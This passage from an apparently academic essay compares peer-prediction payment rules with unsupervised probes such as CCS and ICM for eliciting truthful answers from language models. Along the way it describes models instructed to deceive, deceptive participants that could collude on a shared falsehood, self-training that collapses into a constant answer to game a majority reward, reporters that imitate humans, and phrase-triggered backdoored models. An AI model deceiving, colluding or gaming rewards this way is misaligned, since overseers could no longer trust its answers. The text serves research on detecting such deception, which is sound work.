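This seems compatible with the findings of Shrivastava and colleagues, because both of these experiments compared ICM's labels with randomly damaged ones, not with bootstrapped ones, which probably also fit together well. Coherence may be valuable even if there is a way to get it with much less compute.

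### Predictable answers can be unlikely

Qiu and colleagues point out that mutual predictability is close to, but different from, the probability that a set of answers occurs together. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% use it on neither. Of that 70%, half put mustard on their burgers and, independently, half put ketchup on their fries, so 17.5% of all people do both.

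For "mayonnaise on both", each answer predicts the other with certainty, so mutual predictability is 2 × ln 1 = 0. For "mustard and ketchup", each answer predicts the other with probability 0.5, so mutual predictability is 2 × ln 0.5 ≈ −1.39. "Mayonnaise on both" also has a higher joint probability, 30% compared with 17.5%.

Now suppose that only 1% of people put mayonnaise on both. About 25% choose mustard and ketchup, so that combination is now far more probable. But the mutual predictability scores haven't changed, because anyone who uses mayonnaise on one still uses it on the other. A search based on mutual predictability can therefore select a rare set of answers that strongly predict one another over a common set whose answers do so less strongly. The views of a small group with a strict ideology might have this structure.

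Calculating the joint probability would avoid this mistake. Qiu and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that favouring jointly probable answers guarantees a minimum accuracy. The guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities match those of the process that produces the right answers. Pretrained models learn from human-written text, so we have less reason for confidence on questions that people usually get wrong.

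A more basic difficulty is that the labels may follow a different concept from the intended one, depending on the dataset. In a comment on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, one reader describes running the method on TruthfulQA and asking the model at intervals to explain its labels. The model described one group as factual statements and the other as myths and misconceptions, much as intended. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it described one group as restraint and the other as assertiveness. That may well be a major difference between the options, but it doesn't determine which option is right.

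### Using the same idea on activations

Another comment on the same post describes a probe based on mutual predictability. It uses *cross-validation*, a standard way to test a classifier on data that it hasn't learned from:

1. Choose a set of labels that obeys the logical rules.
2. Divide the examples into several groups.
3. Train an ordinary probe on the activations and labels of all but one group, and measure its loss on the group left out.
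4. Repeat step 3 for each group and add up the losses.
5. Search for the set of labels with the lowest total.

In a first test on Llama 2 13B, with 100 unlabelled training examples, this method closed nearly the whole gap on most datasets to a probe trained on correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues later compared its probe directly with the CCS probe, which the first test had suggested it might improve on. The two performed about equally well, and often nearly as well as the probe trained on correct labels. The commenter has since become more sceptical that mutual predictability explains ICM's success.

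Shrivastava and colleagues think the two probes perform alike because both favour a wide *margin*, or gap, between the two groups of examples. Suppose six texts have values of −3, −2.5, −2, 2, 2.5 and 3 along some direction in the activations. If the negative values all have one label and the positive values the other, a probe trained on any five texts will easily predict the label of the sixth. If the labels alternate, it will often be wrong. Cross-validation therefore favours labels that split the texts at the gap. The confidence term in CCS has a similar effect, because it rewards probes that put texts far from the boundary between "true" and "false".

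Any strong feature can create such a gap, including an irrelevant word at the end of a prompt. The commenter's interest in using ICM to find out what a model knows depends on how well ICM works when the model's beliefs differ from what it knows people want to hear. Canavan and colleagues' tests with misleading features included bootstrapping but not ICM.

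## Peer prediction applied to language models

Internal Coherence Maximization uses one model to predict each label from the others. Other researchers have stayed closer to the original peer prediction setting, replacing the human graders with several language models. Developers can use the resulting scores to compare models or as a *reward*, the quantity a model is trained to increase. Like paid graders, models trained this way can end up in an uninformative equilibrium.

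### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on models with 135 million to 405 billion weights. They wanted a way to evaluate models stronger than any judge people trust.

In their method, several models, the *participants*, answer a question. In each round, one participant is the *source* and another is the *target*. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns the difference:

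score = ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

Each participant takes both roles with every other participant, and its final score is its average as a source.

Suppose the participants are graders A and B, and the expert knows the joint probability table for their answers. If both say "yes", A's report raises the expert's probability for B's answer from 0.5 to 0.68, so A earns ln(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.307. If A says "yes" and B says "no", A's report lowers the probability for B's answer from 0.5 to 0.32, and A earns about −0.446. An honest A expects to earn 0.68 × 0.307 − 0.32 × 0.446 ≈ 0.066, which is Shannon's mutual information between the two graders' answers. If A always reports the opposite of what she sees, she expects about −0.205.

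With language models, the expert calculates the probability of the target's whole answer, word by word. The prompt describes two students called Alice and Bob, shows how each answered three earlier questions, and gives Alice's answer to a new one. The expert then predicts Bob's. Answers typically run to between 300 and 1,000 words, and the score covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so the method works on free text, where a majority vote would not. But a similar style may also make one answer easier to predict from the other.

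### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that each participant has a private answer, which it can report as is or change, and that all participants and experts share a prior about how these answers are related. Then honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. This follows from information monotonicity, since the expected score is the mutual information between two reports. The expert also has a reason to be honest, because it is scored with the logarithmic rule.

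As under other rules, however, relabelling can pay as much as honesty.

The graders' scores depend on whether the expert knows their strategy. If both graders always say "yes" and the expert knows it, each report has a probability of 1 with or without the other, and the graders earn zero. If the expert still expects honest reports, each grader earns 0.307, almost five times what honesty would earn. The theorem avoids this problem because, in equilibrium, the expert's probabilities must be correct for whatever strategies the participants use. In the experiments, however, the expert was a fixed model with only three earlier answers from each participant to learn from.

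The theorem also assumes that each participant receives only one signal, so it doesn't rule out participants scoring higher by reporting an easily observed signal, such as whether a proof is typed, than by reporting honestly.

The second theorem replaces the shared prior with many different ones. Every participant and expert draws its prior from the same population, and two numbers limit how much the priors can vary. I₀ limits how far one participant's answer can shift the log-probability of another's. L₀ limits how far two priors can differ in the log-probability they give the same answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can gain more than ε by abandoning honesty alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least:

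(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + number of possible answers/δ)

A large, varied group is meant to remove the reward for a lie tailored to a few particular agents. But for yes-or-no questions with I₀ = 0.45, L₀ = 0.2, and both ε and δ at 0.05, the formula requires more than 800 participants and as many experts. If the answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, one of the paper's own examples, the formula requires more than a million of each, even if I₀ and L₀ stay the same.

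Smaller groups may well be enough, since the formula gives a sufficient size, not a minimum. But the main experiments used four participants and often a single expert, so the theorem offers them little direct support. Both theorems also consider only one participant deviating at a time, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so neither rules out collusion.

### Undoing training in deception

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 subjects and set the correct answers aside. They had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer each question and told one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one sixtieth of Llama's size.

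The researchers had also trained a copy of Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they trained it by *direct preference optimization* on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer prediction score. This method makes the higher-scoring answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when the researchers built the pairs from a judge model's ratings, even when the judge was Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times the size of SmolLM-135M.

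This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but the set-up was favourable. Three of the four participants were answering honestly, so the scores could draw on an honest majority. The researchers also calculated the scores before training began, so the model could not try new answers and adjust to the expert's scores. A harder test of their claim that the method is robust against optimization pressure would keep scoring new answers as the model changed. The same training had little effect on the ordinary version of Llama, which suggests that the training restored honest answers without adding much knowledge.

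### Why a weaker expert may do better

In further tests, Qiu and colleagues gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions, then checked how well the scores separated the two groups. Peer prediction generally did better when the expert was much smaller than the participants, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers found the same pattern with participants from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

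They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone and gains little from a witness. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest one helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage.

The same happens in the running example. If the expert can also read the proof and judges it correctly 80% of the time, the value of A's honest report falls from 0.066 to about 0.034, and the difference between honest and reversed reports shrinks from 0.27 to 0.15. If the expert is always right, A's report gives the expert no new information about B's, and every strategy scores zero.

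Qiu and colleagues also measured how well scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers. The participants were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The table shows the correlations for peer prediction, for a method based on consistency between answers, and for a model acting as a judge. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency | Judge |
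|---|---|---|---|
| **135 million** | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **360 million** | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| **0.5 billion** | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| **1 billion** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| **3 billion** | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| **7 billion** | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was best with the three smallest models, but the 7-billion-parameter judge was the most accurate overall. With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to receive lower peer prediction scores than wrong ones.

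The juror comparison implies only that a strong expert's scores should tell us little, so it doesn't explain these negative figures, which mean that the scores favour mistakes. One possible explanation is that shared mistakes surprise a strong expert more than correct answers do. Suppose the expert gives a correct answer a probability of 0.9 in advance and 0.95 after seeing that the source agrees. The source earns ln(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.05. If a wrong answer goes from 0.05 to 0.3 because the source made the same mistake, the source earns ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 1.79. Zhang and colleagues raised a similar concern about rewarding only the agreement that a capable model cannot predict.

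All the correlations are low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can account for only part of it. If half the answers were correct and a bell-shaped score separated them perfectly from the rest, the correlation would still be about 0.8. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation rose to 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These averages may help someone compare models across many questions but are less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

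Factors other than the expert's size also matter. In another comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored the honest version of a model higher than the deceptive version on 66% to 81% of questions, although most of the participants were smaller than it. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, did so on only 44% to 70%. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers. This seems necessary because the wrong expert can reverse the ranking, but it means the method needs some correct labels in practice.

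### Two or three deceptive models out of four

Qiu and colleagues gave deceptive instructions to one, two or three of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B to see what happens when several participants deceive. They tried two experts, Mistral-7B and the much smaller SmolLM-360M. The table shows which participants earned higher scores.

| Deceptive participants | Mistral-7B as expert | SmolLM-360M as expert |
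|---|---|---|
| **1 of 4** | honest | honest |
| **2 of 4** | deceptive | honest |
| **3 of 4** | deceptive | no consistent winner |

With Mistral-7B, peer prediction stopped rewarding honesty once half of the participants were deceptive. It was more resistant to deception with SmolLM-360M, consistent with the earlier finding about weak experts.

The researchers also tested whether a single participant would gain by changing its behaviour while the other three stayed the same. With SmolLM-360M, honesty scored higher on average in all three cases. An equilibrium depends on this comparison, and the result is encouraging because it suggests that a lone model in a deceptive group could still improve its score by becoming honest. But someone who sees only the final scores can't make this comparison, and when three participants were deceptive, she couldn't reliably tell from the scores which model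 to trust.

The deceptive models in these tests colluded only in the sense that they had the same instructions. Each wrote its answer separately, without agreeing on a particular falsehood, and no one trained the participants to raise their scores together. A question usually has many wrong answers, so independent liars will often contradict one another, which makes their answers less useful for predicting each other's. Models that had agreed on one false answer, or on a rule for choosing one, would be easier to predict. The tests show that peer prediction can fail against deceptive models that don't coordinate, but not how badly it would do against models that do.

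### Paying models by the determinant rule

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant rule to language models. The paper responds to the *consensus game* (Jacob and colleagues, 2023), in which a *generator* writes an answer, a *discriminator* labels it correct or incorrect, and both earn a reward for agreeing.

This is output agreement with two players, and Chen and colleagues criticise it for the familiar reason. If the generator writes a wrong answer when asked for a right one, the discriminator earns more by calling it correct. Their alternative uses several discriminators, which they pay for their relation to each other:

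1. The generator answers a batch of questions.
2. Three discriminators, each a different model with about 7 billion weights, separately label every answer.
3. Kong's determinant rule sets a payment for each pair of discriminators.
4. Each discriminator's probabilities shift towards the labels that would raise its total payment.
5. After ten rounds of shifts, the majority label stands in for the truth, and the generator earns a reward when its answer fits that label.

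The models' weights don't change. Only the probabilities attached to the labels do, so the method costs much less than training.

The next table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that the majority vote got right. ARC contains school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The middle column shows the best result from the four earlier methods in the comparison, which include the consensus game.

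| | Consensus game | Best earlier method | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC, easy** | 88.6 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| **ARC, challenge** | 77.5 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| **MMLU** | 59.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| **GPQA** | 16.5 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The gains on ARC's harder questions and MMLU are large. On GPQA, every method scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the determinant. Three discriminators that repeatedly adjust to each other's labels might improve under a simpler reward too. The fairest test would change only the reward rule.

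### How much rests on an honest start

As with the graders, let a be the probability that a discriminator reports "correct" after judging an answer correct, and b the probability that it reports "correct" after judging an answer incorrect. If the other discriminators' strategies stay fixed, its expected payment is proportional to (a − b)². The expected payment is therefore highest when the discriminator always reports its judgment (a = 1, b = 0) or always reports the opposite (a = 0, b = 1).

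The payment rewards a stronger relation between labels and judgements, but the discriminator's starting point determines whether the labels end up correct or reversed. A discriminator that starts with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 can raise its payment by becoming more honest, while one that starts with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 can raise it by becoming more consistently wrong. If a equals b, a small change in either direction makes almost no difference to the payment, so the updates get no useful signal about which way to move.

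Chen and colleagues deal with this by requiring each discriminator's probabilities to stay close to those of a truthful one. They suggest starting with a model already fine-tuned to be truthful and limiting how far it can move. They state in their main convergence theorem that the discriminators will reach the game's "unique" equilibrium, in which all of them are truthful. But the determinant rule also has equilibria in which all the discriminators swap the labels or ignore the question, so the truthful equilibrium can be unique only if the restriction excludes the others.

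They also prove that each discriminator's average payment approaches that of the best fixed strategy, assuming that the payment is *concave* near the truthful strategy, meaning that its graph never curves upwards there. But the graph of (a − b)² curves upwards everywhere, so the assumption fails when a discriminator uses the same strategy for every question, which the rule's proof of honesty requires. In this simple case, a discriminator that starts on the honest side will still move towards honesty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

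Their results also suggest that the discriminators did more than report their own judgements honestly. On ARC's harder questions, one model's accuracy rose from 57% to 86%, which is unlikely to come from reporting an unchanged signal more honestly. The updates adjust the probabilities for each question separately, using payments that depend on the other models' labels, so the weaker models probably learned from the stronger ones. This may be a good way to combine opinions, but Kong's proof that honesty always earns the highest payment doesn't cover it. These separate adjustments could also produce the coordinated patterns that Frongillo described, although ten small steps from a sensible start may be too few to reach one.

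Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent given the truth, because each model processes the answer separately. But separately run models can still share misconceptions that they learned from similar text. One of the discriminators was the same model as the generator, so it may have found the generator's mistakes convincing.

It is reasonable to assume that an ordinary model trying to answer correctly starts out honest. The assumption is much less reasonable for a model that developers suspect of deception, because they would need to know the model was honest before they could rely on the guarantee.

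### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer can also apply output agreement to a single model, using the model's own samples as the peers. The developer samples many answers to the same question, treats the most common final answer as correct, and rewards every sample that matches it.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried this with the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They sampled 32 answers per question, trained the model on three sets of mathematics problems, and tested it on competition problems from other sources. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. When trained on two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. When trained on the third and hardest, DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of a model trained on the same set with correct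 answers.

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earned a high reward because the samples all matched, like the reports of two graders who always say "yes", and the rule does not subtract the agreement between answers to different questions.

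He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that this rise and fall is common. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, one based on majority votes and four on the model's confidence in its own text. Accuracy rose and later fell in nearly every configuration, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. The type of failure varied with the reward. Rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition.

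They also describe how majority rewards *sharpen* a model's existing preferences. Suppose 60% of a model's samples give the same answer to a question, and training has a standard penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With one choice of penalty, the model that best balances reward and penalty gives that answer 80% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 92% and then 97%. Real training steps move only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the numbers are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards, the model's main answer switched between right and wrong on only three. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that, under a majority reward, all of the probability ends up on the model's most likely answer.

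Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish random variation in the vote from cases where the model usually gives the wrong answer. If each sample is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 31 samples is right about 87% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each sample is right 40% of the time, those figures are about 13% and 2%. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the votes are least reliable on the questions whose correct labels are hardest to get.

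### Why wrong votes can still help

Training a model on its own majority votes can raise its accuracy on new questions, which is surprising if the votes only reinforce what the model already tends to say. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to how training combines many questions. Each step updates the model's shared weights using the combined effects of a whole batch. At the batch sizes studied, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels that push the weights in unrelated directions largely cancel out, while correct labels tend to push in a common direction.

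They tested this by corrupting the correct labels in two ways and comparing the resulting direction with the original. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the new direction points partly the opposite way.

| Labels changed | Chosen at random | Chosen by the length of the response |
|---|---|---|
| **About 10%** | 1.00 | 0.77 |
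| **About 20%** | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| **About 31%** | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Unrelated mistakes did little harm, but the same number of mistakes reversed the direction when they followed a shared rule. Peer graders might use a signal like length, which takes little effort to judge. The mistakes in real majority votes looked more like random ones, and the direction from those votes matched the direction from correct labels almost exactly.

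Training on correct labels still worked better over time. After 20 steps, the model's majority answers on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems were 77.2% accurate with majority rewards and 84.5% accurate with correct labels, up from 74.7% before training. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to do worse where many answers share a misconception. Their runs were too short to show whether the errors would eventually build up and cause a collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw.

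The starting model matters too. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority rewards improved only models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed towards a single output after about 500 steps. A small Llama model that had failed to improve began to do so after the researchers trained it further on mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning.

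### Delaying or preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat et al. found that accuracy peaked at almost the same step on several test sets, so a small set of labelled problems was enough to choose when to stop. They also delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities, which can be selected without labels. He et al. avoided the collapse by using very small sets of problems. With so few problems, the model can settle on an answer to each, after which the reward does little to change the model further.

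*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares votes on a question with votes on a reworded version. This kept the accuracy of the votes stable in tests on three Qwen models, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. The comparison should catch answers that depend on the wording. But a model that gives the same answer to every question would still pass this check, so the check makes that empty solution harder to reach but doesn't rule it out.

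If the labels are fixed before training, a model can't score well by giving the same answer to every problem, because that answer would match few of the labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then used those votes as labels throughout training. Training remained stable, and the model reached about the same accuracy as with constantly updated votes. However, Wilson and colleagues found that the original model's votes pushed training in the right direction much more weakly than fresh votes did. Fixed votes also preserve any mistake that the original model made consistently.

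## How the assumptions and failures of the two approaches compare

The payment rules and the searches inside models all rely on a pattern in answers that nobody can check. The pattern leads to the right answers only under certain conditions, which the table lists for yes-or-no questions. The last column covers the method in which an expert model scores how well one model's answer predicts another's.

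| | Single-question rules | Many-question rules | CCS | ICM | Scoring by an expert model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known beforehand** | the prior, for peer prediction; nothing, for output agreement and the truth serum | at most, that honest answers tend to agree | exactly one answer is right, and both answers are fairly common | logical rules linking some of the claims | nothing, but the models must share a prior or form a large, varied group |
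| **Questions needed** | one | three or four | usually hundreds | hundreds in the tests | one |
| **Sources independent given the truth** | yes, for peer prediction and the truth serum | only if pay is to reflect accuracy | no, there is one network | no, there is one network | not required |
| **Strongest shared pattern must be** | the judgement the designer wants | the judgement the designer wants | truth, after the subtraction | the concept in the prompt | the models' honest answers |
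| **What fixes the labels** | nothing, except an uneven prior in peer prediction | an outside fact | an outside fact | what the model associates with "True" | nothing in the theory |

The numbers of questions the two approaches need aren't directly comparable. The determinant rule needs only four proofs to reward honesty on average, although any single payment is mostly noise. A probe usually needs more data because it has thousands of weights to set, but Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, though the results varied a lot between datasets.

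They also name two conditions that the table leaves out. The model must be able to judge whether a text is true, and it must do so while processing the text. A designer can pay a grader enough to make reading the proof worthwhile, but a researcher with a probe can only hope that the network did the equivalent work.

### Constant answers

A probe that gives 1 to every "yes" text and 0 to every "no" text fails in much the same way as two graders who always say "yes". Correlated agreement and CCS address this failure similarly, by subtracting something that stays the same across questions.

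But the subtraction in CCS is weaker. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b with pairs of statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They subtracted each group's average and gave the two groups the same spread. At the last layer, the probe still gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Its loss was only 0.009, but it was right just 55% of the time.

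A linear probe can't separate the two groups completely after the subtraction, but this probe had an extra layer that let it learn more complicated boundaries. Suppose ordinary statements have a value of 0.5 four times out of five and −2 otherwise, while negated statements have −0.5 four times out of five and 2 otherwise. Both groups average zero and have the same spread, and no single cut-off separates them. A probe with an extra layer can learn to put 0.5 and −2 in the same group.

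Graders have no such way round correlated agreement, which always pays zero for constant answers.

### Reversed labels

Relabelling is the closest match of the four. Reversing every answer changes neither the graders' pay nor the CCS loss, and in both cases one reliable outside fact can settle which labelling is correct. The risk is greater for the probe because its labels can be reversed without anyone coordinating the swap.

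One fact may not always be enough, however. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, mention that a model might store truth along one direction but reverse it for some subjects. A researcher who checked the sign on algebra could then get every geometry question wrong.

Graders could do the same thing by swapping their answers only for geometry. They would still agree on 68% of shared proofs and half of unrelated ones, and so still earn 0.18. The designer would need an outside fact for each subject.

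### Easy cues and prominent features

Graders earn more by reporting whether work is typed than by reporting whether it is correct, and a probe that detects typing can reach a CCS loss of zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves much the same thing for CCS that Gao and colleagues proved for payment rules, which is that the score alone can't single out the property people want.

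But graders rely on easy cues and probes pick up prominent features for different reasons. Reading a proof takes effort, so a grader may go by how it is typed even if grading honestly pays slightly more. The network has finished its computation before the probe starts, and reading truth from the activations takes no more effort than reading anything else. Which feature the probe picks up depends on how strongly each one shows up in the activations.

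A cue that is obvious to people may therefore have little effect on a probe. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, for example, extra punctuation did little harm. A researcher who lists the shortcuts that lazy graders might take could easily miss the features that mislead a probe.

### Colluding groups and shared mistakes

Graders who agree on a false answer can look like good graders. The nearest equivalent inside a model is a mistake that makes many of its representations wrong in a consistent way, such as a misconception common in its training text.

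This is the weakest match. Colluding graders still have honest impressions of the proof, so a better rule might get them to report those. But if every grader sincerely believes the same falsehood, even a perfect rule will elicit that falsehood. Separating the graders or changing their pay won't help, because they aren't hiding anything.

Qiu and colleagues were concerned that their scores might only measure how similar an answer was to those of an honest majority. To test this, they compared honest and deceptive versions of three models from different families, so that half of the six participants were deceptive. Weaker experts still tended to be better at telling the two groups apart.

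This makes it less likely that the method depends on an honest majority or on similar models. It is much weaker evidence about how the method handles shared mistakes, because the honest versions could all repeat a misconception and still look more honest than the deceptive ones.

### A bad probe is not an equilibrium

When two graders always say "yes", each does so because the other does. If a designer changes the payments or what the graders expect of each other, they may change their answers. A fixed network does not respond to incentives or expectations in this way. If a probe finds typing instead of correctness, the problem is identification, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well.

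Multiplying every payment by ten can persuade a grader to read the proofs. The CCS loss, however, is minimized by the same probes even when it is made ten times larger, so the researcher needs different data or a further assumption.

Herrmann and Levinstein explain why the usual tools for measuring human beliefs don't carry over to language models. Researchers can offer to pay a model according to a proper scoring rule, but it can't receive the money, and money may not motivate it anyway.

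In probing, the score applies to the probe, not the model. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the CCS loss isn't a proper scoring rule. A probe that gives the two halves of a pair 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.04, and moving to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, whatever the model's confidence. At best, such a probe shows which answer the model rates as more likely, but not its level of confidence.

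Developers reintroduce incentives when they use a score in training, so a model trained against a probe may come to respond to it.

### Two readings by one network

Agreement between graders is evidence because they make separate mistakes. If the graders are equally accurate and right more often than not, and their answers are independent given the truth, the designer can work out their accuracy from how often they agree. Two graders with accuracy a agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so an agreement rate of 0.68 means a = 0.8.

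Both halves of a contrast pair come from one network rather than from separate witnesses. The network processes the same question twice, with a different answer at the end each time, so an error in how it represents the question will probably affect both halves.

Suppose grader B copies grader A's answer on some proofs and judges the rest independently. Each is still right 80% of the time. The third column shows the accuracy a designer would calculate by wrongly assuming that the graders always worked independently.

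| Proofs on which B copies A | They agree | Calculated accuracy | Chance the proof is correct if both say "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| **Half** | 84% | 91% | 86% |
| **90%** | 97% | 98% | 81% |
| **All** | 100% | 100% | 80% |

As B copies more, the graders look more reliable, but B's answer adds less information. A contrast pair is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top, though nobody has measured its position. A perfectly consistent probe could be reading a belief that is wrong 20% of the time.

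Consistency can still rule out some features. A feature that gives both halves of every pair the same high probability can't be truth. But passing the test doesn't independently confirm that a feature is truth. The same applies to ICM, where one model predicts each label from the other labels. Using several models would help, to the extent that they make different mistakes.

### Translating a model or imitating a person

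Designers use payment rules to learn what people believe. If grader A sincerely misjudges a proof, a good rule still rewards her for saying what she thinks, and the designer hopes to correct her mistake by combining several reports. People who use probes, however, often want to know what is true, and they usually test a probe by counting how many answers it gets right. Knowing what the model believes helps them mainly when the model is likely to be right.

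*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary case in which the model is right and people are wrong. An AI guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after different sequences of actions. Some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. The AI has to take the swap into account to predict the picture, but a person who sees the picture would think the diamond was safe.

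A *reporter* is an added part of the AI that uses its internal computations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple cases that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the AI's model of the world that correspond to human concepts. If the AI keeps track of what is at each point in the room, for example, the translator checks those points for a diamond.
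- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

The translator and the simulator have the same loss on the training questions. But if the thief leaves a fake diamond, the translator reports that the real one is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If the training answers contain mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces them.

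Output agreement gives graders a reason to act like the simulator, by reporting what they expect a colleague to say.

The truth usually takes a grader more work than the easy cue, but it could take a reporter less. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so a translator might only have to look up the answer, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalising reporters that need a lot of computation. They found that this could fail if the AI's model of the world was so large that translating it took longer than imitating a person. They didn't rule out that well-chosen training questions could give the translator the advantage.

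Christiano and colleagues also considered checking answers for consistency across different situations. For instance, a person might compare two nearly identical cases of tampering, only one of which is visible to people. A reporter that mentioned tampering only in the visible case would look suspicious. But they suspect that a dishonest reporter could always find a way to pass such checks, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call this argument "very far from watertight", but it fits what later happened with CCS, where wrong answers passed a much simpler check.

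### What counts as a model's belief

A probe can also be accurate without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a woman who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. Her forecasts are always right and depend entirely on what he tells her, but they aren't what he believes, and he still invests according to his own beliefs.

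Whether this is a problem depends on what the forecasts are for. An investor would be happy with them, but someone checking whether the uncle was lying would be badly misled, because his sincere statements would all contradict them. A probe meant to detect lies could fail in the same way.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for treating a representation inside a model as a belief. The representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

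1. **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
2. **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement.
3. **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way for every subject.
4. **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

Their earlier experiments show why accuracy isn't enough. At three layers of LLaMA 30b, probes trained on labeled statements about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

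Coherence isn't enough either, because a property such as being both true and commonly believed can pass the same consistency test as truth.

The fourth requirement partly makes up for the lack of incentives. Payment gives a grader a reason to base her report on her own judgement. With a model, researchers can instead change the activations along a direction and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the probe may be detecting information that the model never uses.

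This test also has limits. A representation of what people believe would help a model imitate human writing, and on questions that people usually get right, it could meet all four requirements fairly well. The requirements would then help rule out the uncle's reversed tips, but not necessarily the human simulator.

It is also hard to check whether a probe has found a belief. In the Halloween experiment, the researchers could tell who was lying because they knew which sweet each player had received, but nobody gives a language model its beliefs this way. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that developers trained to misbehave when a certain phrase appeared. Such a model might be deceiving people strategically or merely reacting to the phrase, and for current models there may be no way to tell which.

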